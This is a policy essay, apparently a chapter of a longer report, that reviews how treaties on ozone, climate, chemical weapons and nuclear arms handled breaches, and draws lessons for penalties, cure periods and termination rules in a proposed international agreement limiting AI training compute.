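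The calculation about false alarms still applies to AI agreements, because it requires only that monitoring is imperfect and that the parties value future cooperation. It applies best to reports and inspections, because these recur often enough for patterns to appear and a party can usually correct a lapse before the others lose much.

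## How graded consequences have worked in other treaties

States have used graded consequences on one another, and their experience is better evidence than studies of canal villages and laboratory games. The treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and chemical weapons all provide a series of steps against a party in breach. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a detailed dispute procedure, but that procedure led to a single, very heavy remedy. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had no penalties, so the United States had to devise its own response when Russia stopped admitting inspectors.

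### Ozone: Russia's late phase-out

Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 must phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UN Environment Programme's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out the possible responses to a breach. The parties may provide assistance, including money, technology and training. They may also issue a caution or suspend specific rights and privileges of the party in breach, for instance in trade or access to funding, with or without a time limit.

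UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) allows a party that doubts another's compliance to write to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat then has two weeks to send a copy to the accused party. The secretariat can also raise a case itself, and a party that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report itself. A committee of ten parties then recommends a response, and the annual meeting of all parties decides. The accused party may explain itself to the committee but may not help draft or adopt the recommendations.

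Russia's case was the first serious test. Developed countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia announced, for itself and several other countries in the region, that they would miss the deadline, and asked for more time. The other parties treated the announcement as a self-report.

The parties met in Vienna that December and did not grant the extension. They recorded that Russia would be in breach in 1996, asked it for a phase-out plan and regular data, supported international funding for the work, and largely confined its exports of the chemicals to former Soviet republics. Russia protested that the export limits discriminated against it, but the other parties adopted the decision.

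In 1998 ten governments pledged about $19 million to help close the seven Russian plants that made CFCs and related chemicals called halons. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late. During the delay, smugglers supplied a black market in Europe and the United States, partly with Russian CFCs.

Patience and conditional funding both contributed to this result. The Global Environment Facility, which paid for much of the conversion of Russian industry, tied its money to the committee's approval, so Russia would have lost funding if it had withheld its data. The assistance was a remedy, but the other parties could also withdraw it.

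The parties have since used the procedure many times, for both developed and developing countries. UNEP lists decisions on France, Greece, Fiji and Guatemala, among others. A typical decision for a developing country sets yearly targets for returning to compliance and includes a warning that other parties may stop supplying the chemical concerned if the country misses those targets. Few cases have gone beyond this warning.

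A five-year delay was tolerable because the damage was limited and the ozone layer could still recover. Under an AI agreement, a similar delay would be tolerable only for supporting duties.

### Climate: the 1.3 rate and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries an emissions allowance for the years 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice and early warnings, and an enforcement branch, which ruled on emission targets, reporting duties and the conditions for trading emission units with other countries. The enforcement branch's ten members served as individuals. Its decisions needed a three-quarters majority that included most members from developed countries and most from developing countries.

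Once experts had reviewed its figures, a country that had exceeded its allowance first got a 100-day cure period to buy units from others. If it was still over, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess, have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and lose the right to sell units. The additional 0.3 tonnes worked as interest on borrowed emissions, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years.

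The economist Scott Barrett saw several weaknesses in this penalty before anyone could incur it. The country in breach had to impose the penalty on itself. It could also negotiate a larger allowance for the next period to offset the deduction, or postpone the debt again. An excess of 100 million tonnes would grow to 130 million after one period and 169 million after two, but a country that kept postponing would never cut anything. The penalty was also legally weak, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences and the parties never adopted one.

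The lighter remedy, suspending a country's right to trade emission units, worked better. In April 2008 the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch found that Greece's system for measuring its emissions did not meet the rules, and suspended its trading rights. Greece fixed the system and regained them that November. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost and regained their trading rights in much the same way. Some of them had large surpluses of units to sell, so they stood to lose revenue until they fixed the problem.

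Advice was less successful. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of the developing countries, asked the facilitative branch to take up the late reports of fifteen developed countries, including Canada, France and Germany. In most of these cases, the branch's members could not reach the three-quarters majority needed either to proceed or to drop the matter. A mild consequence needs a low voting threshold, or parties will have trouble using it for the minor breaches it is meant for.

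Canada's case was about the target itself. Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990, which gave it an average allowance of about 560 million tonnes a year. It emitted around 700 million tonnes a year, which would put it about 700 million tonnes over its five-year allowance. At the 1.3 rate, the deduction would be roughly 910 million tonnes.

On 15 December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. The other countries had until November 2015 to balance their emissions accounts, so Canada left almost three years before the heaviest penalty could have applied to it.

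Canada probably withdrew mainly to avoid the cost of keeping its commitment, rather than to escape the penalty. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that buying enough units to comply would cost about C$14 billion, and he objected that the protocol did not limit the emissions of the United States and China. The exit clause let Canada leave lawfully on one year's notice, so no remedy for breach could burden it more than leaving would.

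### Chemical weapons: Syria's lost vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. An Executive Council of 41 states oversees compliance from day to day, and the Conference, in which every party has a vote, decides on the heavier remedies.

The OPCW handled ordinary lapses with informal clarifications, technical assistance and Council decisions that set targets for the state concerned. Trapp (2019) judged in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these methods worked well until Syrian forces used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Trapp worked in senior posts at the OPCW for 13 years, so this is partly an insider's view, but he does not extend that favourable judgment to the Syrian case, which he says split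 the OPCW's governing bodies along geopolitical lines.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the heavier steps (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*). If the Council asks a state to correct a problem by a deadline and the state doesn't, the Conference may restrict or suspend that state's rights and privileges until it acts. If forbidden activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to all parties. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It cannot expel a state, because Article VIII protects every party's membership.

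Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Western pressure and declared a chemical weapons stockpile. Other states removed the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. The three attacks affected at least 106 people.

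The Council responded on 9 July 2020 by giving Syria a cure period of 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare all its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the text of the decision, left all of Syria's obligations in force and restored its rights only if it completed everything the Council had asked for.

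The motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. The Conference needs two thirds of the members present and voting, which excludes abstentions, so the motion had 85 per cent support. If abstentions had counted, it would have had 64 per cent and failed. Many opponents said that the OPCW had become politicised and questioned the legitimacy of its investigators, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

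There is no sign that the suspension changed the conduct of Bashar al-Assad's government. The rights mattered little to it, and Reuters later called their loss "largely symbolic". Heavier penalties through the Security Council were unavailable because Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syrian chemical weapons in February 2017. The suspension came more than four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and Syria kept obstructing inspectors afterward until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

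The new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The same month, the OPCW Director-General's report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), stated that Syria had still not completed any of the measures on the Council's list. Nineteen of the 26 questions about the original declaration remained open, and inspectors had visited only about 20 of more than 100 additional suspected locations.

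The 2021 condition would have kept Syria's rights suspended, but in November 2025 the Conference allowed the Council to restore them after considering "any progress made". The Conference specified in *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025) that the decision creates no precedent. Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring the motion (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). AP (2026) noted that Syria was the first member state to face this sanction.

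The Council had good reason to relax the condition, because the new government was cooperating but could not quickly account for weapons that its predecessor had hidden. Insisting on complete disclosure would have punished it for Assad's secrecy. But the next state to lose its rights may expect the OPCW to be flexible again, whatever it says about precedent. The parties could have avoided this dilemma by also restoring rights in stages, for instance by returning the vote once inspectors had full access and eligibility for office once the declaration was complete.

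Suspending Syria's rights but not its membership had one lasting benefit. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses that Syria remained the same party with the same duties after the change of government. He explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the suspension did not even bar Syria from attending meetings. Had Syria left or lost its membership, the OPCW might have had to wait for the new government to join before it could send inspectors.

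### The Iran deal and its single heavy remedy

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted IAEA inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

One of the limits allowed Iran to keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor that can produce plutonium for weapons. In February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, 0.7 per cent over the limit, and Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad. Between this overrun and the next, the United States agreed to buy 32 tonnes for $8.6 million, which gave Iran an outlet for its surplus. In November, inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent over the limit, and Iran shipped 11 tonnes to Oman.

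No government used the formal dispute procedure. The IAEA's director general raised his concern with Iran, and diplomats settled the rest. They also had a reason to avoid a legal argument. The deal described 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to offer any excess for export, so Iran could argue that it hadn't exceeded a limit. The breaches were tiny, inspectors detected them at once, and Iran corrected both. Critics in Washington still argued that Iran had tested its partners twice in one year without penalty.

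A formal complaint would have gone to a joint commission of the parties for 15 days, and then to ministers, an advisory board or both for another 15. After a final 5 days back in the commission, the complaining state could stop performing its own commitments in whole or in part, or notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the UN sanctions lifted. If it didn't, all the earlier sanctions returned.

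Diplomats called this last step snapback. It reversed the usual effect of a veto, so Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, and neither Russia nor China could prevent it. But the mechanism restored every UN sanction at once, whatever Iran had done. A state could in principle suspend only part of its own commitments, but the procedure included no guidance on which part to suspend for a given breach.

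The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran at first continued to comply, according to IAEA reports cited in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A year later it began to abandon the deal's limits one by one, giving the European parties about 60 days to restore its economic benefits before each new step.

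| Date | Limit that Iran stopped observing |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | 300 kg of enriched uranium in stock |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Restrictions on research into faster centrifuges |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | The number of centrifuges |

Iran was in effect applying its own graded scheme, with cure periods and a promise to reverse each step if the others complied. It failed too, because the Europeans could not make their banks and companies defy American sanctions.

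The three European governments started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not complete it. No single step by Iran seemed worth giving up the deal for, although each was too serious to ignore, and Iranian officials had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the UN sanctions returned. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this material, enough for some ten bombs if enriched further.

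Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their right to do so expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran declared in October that the deal's restrictions had ended, and in November it cancelled its latest arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections.

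The design of the remedy explains only part of this. Iran was complying when the United States left, and once American sanctions had taken away most of Iran's benefits, the remaining parties had little to offer or withhold. But the procedure had no remedy for a stock of 400 kg or enrichment to 4.5 per cent that was stronger than a private word, like the one about heavy water, and weaker than the return of every UN sanction. The Europeans waited more than five years, and by the time they acted, the breach had grown far beyond anything the deal was meant to allow.

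### New START and responses in kind

New START, in force from 5 February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To check compliance, each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and both regularly exchanged data and gave notice when they moved missiles. A joint commission handled disputes, but it decided by consensus, so the accused country could block a finding against itself.

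Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In January 2023 the US State Department formally accused Russia of non-compliance. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States replied that the suspension had no legal effect and that Russia was still bound.

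The United States then took countermeasures that copied Russia's omissions. In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data, though in May it published its current warhead total, 1,419, to encourage Russia to do the same. From June it also stopped most notices about the location and status of its missiles and launchers, withheld flight data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It still announced launches of ballistic missiles in advance, under an older agreement meant to prevent an accidental war. The State Department described the measures as proportionate and reversible, and offered to lift them once Russia complied.

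The measures satisfied most of the conditions in the law of countermeasures, and neither side openly abandoned the warhead limit. But the measures did not persuade Russia to resume inspections. Russia had stopped them over a war, which mattered more to it than losing American data. The response also left each side knowing less about the other's forces, which made both somewhat less safe. By January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

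The countermeasures were easy to reverse, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor, before there was an opportunity to reverse them. Putin had offered the previous September to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments never turned the offer into an agreement.

### The five records side by side

| Agreement | Were the low steps used? | Did they restore compliance? | Did the high steps drive parties out? | Could the accused block a decision? |
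|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, often | Usually, and in Russia's case about five years late | No | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, mainly the loss of trading rights | Yes, for faults in measuring and reporting | Canada left before they could apply | No, but it could leave on a year's notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes for routine lapses, no for Syria | No | No, but an ally could veto UN sanctions |
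| Iran deal | Yes, informally | Yes for heavy water, no for the departures from 2019 | Iran had already stopped complying, and then declared the deal over | No |
| New START | Yes, as improvised countermeasures | No | No | Yes in the joint commission, but it could not stop the countermeasures |

The low steps worked when a party had made a mistake, lacked money or cared little about the breach. Neither the low steps nor the heavier ones reversed a breach by a government with a strong reason to continue, such as Assad's in a civil war or Putin's in a confrontation with the West. Five cases are far too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample, but they give little reason to hope that well-designed graded consequences can persuade a determined government.

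These cases also give little evidence that penalties drive parties out of treaties. Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout its suspension. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol more to escape the cost of compliance than to escape the penalty. Iran rejected the remaining restrictions of the 2015 nuclear deal after UN sanctions snapped back, but it had dropped the most important ones years earlier.

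Letting the accused party block a decision did clear harm only in New START, where the joint commission could do nothing about the inspections. The other four agreements avoided this problem in different ways. The reversed veto in the Iran deal was the most ingenious, but it depended on three Western governments holding permanent seats on the Security Council. China and Russia are unlikely to accept the same arrangement for AI unless they can also trigger it.

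Speed may matter more for AI than any of the four questions. Syria kept its vote for four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and Kyoto's accounts for 2008 stayed open until 2015. Snapback, the fastest of the formal procedures, took at least 65 days from a first complaint, which is long enough for several forbidden training runs on hidden chips.

### Enforcement against assistance

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s over whether treaties need penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail, the cause is more often an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change requires. The Chayeses argued that sanctions are costly, that governments seldom agree to apply them, and that they don't help a state that doesn't know how to comply. They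 recommended that treaty bodies should instead clarify the rules, collect data, give help and press the state to explain itself.

This account fits Russia's CFC case and the Greek emissions figures well, although even in those cases the helpers had something they could withhold. It fits Syria badly, because Assad's government knew it was forbidden to use sarin.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but argued that this is because most treaties require little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. They called the size of the required change a treaty's depth. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties, and evidence from shallow treaties can't show that deep ones will work without them.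 The two sides disagree less about past treaties than about how more demanding ones would work.

Comparisons between treaties have a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that ten states consider a treaty. Six would comply in any case, and the other four would each have an even chance of breaching it. If the penalties are mild, all ten join, and on average two breach. If the penalties are severe, the four doubtful states stay out and no member breaches. Compliance among members rises from 80 to 100 per cent, although the penalties have not changed any state's conduct and four states now have no duties under the treaty.

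In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period had complied, nine of them by acquiring units from abroad. The United States had never joined, and Canada had left. Russia and Ukraine complied without effort because their allowances were far above what they emitted after Soviet industry collapsed. We can therefore learn very little from this record about how the 1.3 penalty rate would have affected a country that found its target hard to meet.

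Five treaties don't provide good enough data to separate the two effects. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had committed to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference disappeared once she accounted for the kinds of state that had signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used another method to compare similar states and still found an effect. Commitments probably change behaviour, but by less than the raw record of compliance suggests.

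A state that stays out of an AI agreement could be more dangerous than a member that occasionally breaches it, because nobody inspects the outsider. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out more effectively than the Kyoto Protocol did. Its parties could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out to avoid penalties lost suppliers and customers. A comparable rule for AI might bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members, though it would put little pressure on a country that makes its own.

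## Whether a minor breach should ever justify suspension or termination

If the parties to a safety agreement end it over a breach, none of them will be inspected under it any longer. That seems a poor response to a minor breach, which a party can still correct. On a strict view, however, any breach of a core limit should free the other parties to suspend their own duties or terminate the agreement. President Ronald Reagan expressed a similar view in late 1987, when he said that no treaty violation could count as "a minor matter". But when the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) quoted him, the United States was still keeping a treaty that it accused the Soviet Union of violating.

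### The case for strictness

Small breaches can add up to a large one. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips in one place without monitoring. Suppose A keeps 17 in each of 60 buildings. No government wants a crisis over one extra chip in a building, but if A links the buildings with a fast enough network, its 1,020 chips could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about eleven days. If the other parties overlook the first extra chip, they may find it hard to decide how many are too many.

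The parties can solve the problem of repeated minor breaches by agreeing in advance how many amount to a serious one, such as three confirmed breaches in a year. Any such number is arbitrary, and a party could plan to commit two breaches a year, but it would still face a remedy for each. Since the agreement can count minor breaches in this way, the risk that they will accumulate is a weak reason to end it at the first one.

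Exceeding a compute limit even slightly could do irreversible harm, because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, with an equal chance that it begins in each tenfold step. Exceeding the limit by four per cent would then have about a 0.6 per cent chance of crossing into danger, which is a lot if the result could be human extinction.

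The same assumption makes the strict response look worse. If B suspends its own limit and trains at three times the ceiling, its run has about a 16 per cent chance of crossing into danger. This is 28 times the risk that A created, and B's response does not undo A's run.

A small excess may also be a sign of a larger one. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A has a secret programme. Suppose also that a state with such a programme shows a small discrepancy in 60 per cent of years, and an honest state in 20 per cent. After one discrepancy, B should raise its estimate to about 14 per cent. That justifies an inspection, but A is still probably honest, and B would lose the right to inspect if it ended the agreement.

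Another argument for strictness is that a single limit is easier to verify than a scale. If every excess has the same consequence, inspectors only need to establish that a run crossed the limit. But the parties can use a single limit to define a breach and still choose among several remedies.

Suspension or termination for a run just over the limit would also depend on the measurement inspectors are most likely to get wrong. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and their estimates of training compute have a standard error of 5 per cent, they will measure a lawful run of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP as over the limit about a third of the time. They would almost never mistake it for a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so suspension or termination is much safer at that level.

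Finally, exit may be a party's only leverage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers could not halt one another's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If A cares little about its reputation, B may have no way to pressure A except by ending its own restraint.

However, B can do this without a special rule for minor breaches, because it can leave under the exit clause. Finke recommends four months' notice, so a ban on terminating for minor breaches would delay B's exit by about that long. In the meantime, B could still put pressure on A through trade or by refusing to sign other treaties.

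### The case against strictness

The parties to any lasting agreement will make honest mistakes. Suppose they file reports, host inspections and carry out training runs a combined 500 times a year, with a 1 per cent chance of a small breach each time. They would average five breaches a year, and the chance of a year without any would be under 1 per cent.

Strict rules would make the parties more careful. A developer that doubts its own count could plan a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 9.8 × 10^23. But care will not prevent every mistake, and a party that fears losing the whole agreement has a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

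If the agreement instead lets the parties decide which mistakes to forgive, a government that wants to leave can use a trivial breach as a pretext. It may also be able to leave without one. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a party's supreme interests, according to Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. But accusing the other side of a breach shifts the blame and may allow a faster exit. In 2019 the United States suspended its duties under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the same day that it gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

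Termination also removes the limits and inspections that protect everyone else. If the parties end a shared training limit because A filed a late report, C and D lose their protection against B as well as against A. The treaty still provides that protection after a minor breach. Governments sometimes argue that a treaty protects nobody once one party ignores it, which may be true after a serious breach.

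A threat that is too large to carry out can leave minor breaches unanswered, as the threat to restore all UN sanctions did for years under the Iran deal. Defenders of strict penalties can reply that even an unlikely punishment deters. If a state would gain 1 unit from a breach and lose 50 if the agreement ended, a 3 per cent chance of termination would be enough to deter it. But each honest mistake would carry the same risk, so with five mistakes a year the agreement would have only a 22 per cent chance of lasting ten years, even if nobody cheated.

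### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could expect to strike first and survive the retaliation. It required each country to place its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could also help guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so each side would have early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

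In 1983 the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 km from the nearest border. It declared the radar a violation in January 1984. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty.

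Soviet leaders nevertheless prepared a counter-accusation. In a November 1987 memo, six of them complained about American radars in Greenland and England (George Washington University's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*). As a last resort, they were willing to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides gave up for ten years their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

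The United States raised the issue of the radar eight times in the treaty's commission for such disputes. But the commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). By July 1988 Reagan had to decide whether to declare a material breach.

The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that Reagan's advisers disagreed sharply. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the radar was part of a recurring pattern that had to stop. The Soviets had paused construction, but Attorney General Edwin Meese compared them to a burglar who has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out of the window.

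General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that one unfinished radar added little to the Soviet Union's ability to break out of the treaty. Max Kampelman of the State Department described the term "material breach" as "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw. Hardly anyone at the meeting wanted to withdraw, although the science adviser, William Graham, thought the United States would be better off without the treaty.

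CIA director William Webster agreed that the breach was material. He predicted that the Soviets would call the declaration a tactic for escaping the treaty and building support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Some American critics had already made a similar charge, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

The US government had no response ready either. An options paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* warned that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing might look weak. The United States could already take any measure the treaty permitted, and needed the declaration only to go beyond the treaty's limits.

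Reagan chose a compromise, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. He pressed the issue at the treaty's five-year review in August and told the Pentagon to study responses, but did not declare a material breach. The United States demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar and said it would not conclude START, a new treaty on strategic weapons, until they did.

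That October, Soviet experts offered to make the radar part of an international space centre and to equip it with American computer components that could not give early warning. The American delegation still demanded that the Soviets destroy the transmitter and receiver buildings, including the foundations (Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988)).

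In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar without conditions. The next month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, one of the six leaders behind the 1987 memo, told parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Dismantling of the radar, which had never operated, began in the spring of 1990.

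The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious breach, so the case for keeping a treaty after a minor one should be stronger. But conditions favoured keeping the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to save it, because it wanted START and feared American missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev was also changing Soviet foreign policy. The United States had time to wait, because the radar was at least three years from operating, whereas a hidden training run could finish in days.

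The dispute also shows that treating several complaints as evidence of a larger plan can mislead. In 1988 the United States said that its complaints, taken together, suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a prohibited nationwide defence. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) instead describes Krasnoyarsk as an early-warning radar meant to cover a gap in the northeast, one of several that the Soviet government approved in 1979. The radar did breach the treaty, but the Soviet Union was probably not preparing a nationwide defence.

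### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, US intelligence believed that Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

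Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 km. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. A group of small training runs could conceal a forbidden one in a similar way, so inspectors need to be able to examine them together.

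The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia would not acknowledge the missile until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then denied that it could fly as far as 500 km. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

At first the United States responded in steps. In December 2017 it announced more diplomacy, economic measures against those who had developed the missile, and research on an American missile, within the treaty's limits. It promised to stop the military and economic measures if Russia complied. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary James Mattis had said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", but could undermine other arms control agreements if the United States did not address it.

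On 20 October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China's missiles, although China was not a party to the treaty. More than six weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance.

In January 2019, Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States demonstrated that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused because a display would not show how far the missile could fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy it. On 2 February, both countries suspended their participation in the INF Treaty.

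Pompeo said the United States could not be "restricted by the treaty while Russia shamelessly violates it", according to CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August, leaving both countries free to deploy the missiles it had banned (Leone 2019, *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty*).

The United States did not invent the violation to get out of the treaty, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation, although Russia still denied it. But Trump also had a reason for leaving that Russia could not remove by complying. A cure period also gives a state less reason to comply when the other side has already announced that it will leave.

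The Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018) argued that the United States and Russia had not exhausted diplomacy, and cited Krasnoyarsk as a precedent. Their officials had held only two working-level meetings on the dispute since Trump took office. But Russia had already deployed its missile, and it seems to have wanted nothing from the United States as much as the Soviets had wanted START. Russia kept the missile through five years of complaints and after the United States left the treaty.

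### Intermediate positions

Neither dispute gives a good reason to suspend safety duties or end an agreement over a minor breach. But both show that the parties need a stronger response than repeated complaints. They have several options between forgiving a breach and ending the agreement.

Counting repeated minor breaches as one serious breach deals with breaches that accumulate, but a fixed threshold is unfair to states that carry out more training runs. Suppose one state carries out 200 runs a year and another 20, and each run has a 1 per cent chance of a small overrun. If three overruns in a year make a serious breach, the first state will commit one about once every three years and the second about once every thousand years, although both are equally careful. The parties should therefore judge the number of breaches relative to the number of runs, and count breaches with the same cause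 as one.

Concealment is a better reason for raising a grade, because it weakens the inspections that all the other duties depend on. Krasnoyarsk shows that this can be hard to apply, since the people who deny a breach may not know the truth. The parties could raise the grade whenever someone acting for a party gives inspectors false information, and let that party's leaders lower it again by promptly correcting the record. Leaders have little reason to admit the truth if the consequence is the same as for continuing to deny it. In the Krasnoyarsk case, almost three years passed between Katayev's note and Shevardnadze's speech.

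The other parties could also suspend only the violator's benefits and keep every safety duty in force. The United States did something similar when it delayed START, although it wanted the treaty too.

An AI agreement might have a better benefit to withhold, namely a higher limit on training compute. Finke expects an agreement on training compute to raise its limit in gradual steps as conditions are met. The parties could keep a violator at the old limit until it corrected its breach, which would penalize it without letting anyone exceed a limit. The delay would have to be short, because a state that falls far behind may be more tempted to cheat.

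Finally, the parties could reserve termination for a list of breaches, such as a secret run at more than three times the limit, permanent expulsion of inspectors, or open repudiation. A list would have narrowed the argument in 1988, when Reagan's advisers could not agree on whether an unfinished radar counted. Such a list would be unusual, since none of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, specifies conditions that end it entirely. Drafters will miss some dangers, so the list might include a general category that requires both a finding by independent assessors and the agreement of a large majority of the parties.

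A minor breach can become serious if the party refuses to correct it. Suppose A exceeds the training limit by four per cent and then refuses to delete or seal the model. Once the cure period ends, the refusal is a separate, deliberate breach and deserves a higher grade. If A then expels the inspectors who come to check the model, it has committed one of the named breaches. Termination would then follow from what A did after the overrun. By contrast, a party that leaves one unimportant report unfiled could lose benefits indefinitely without giving the others a reason to end the agreement.

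### Why supporters of a halt and of pacing would differ

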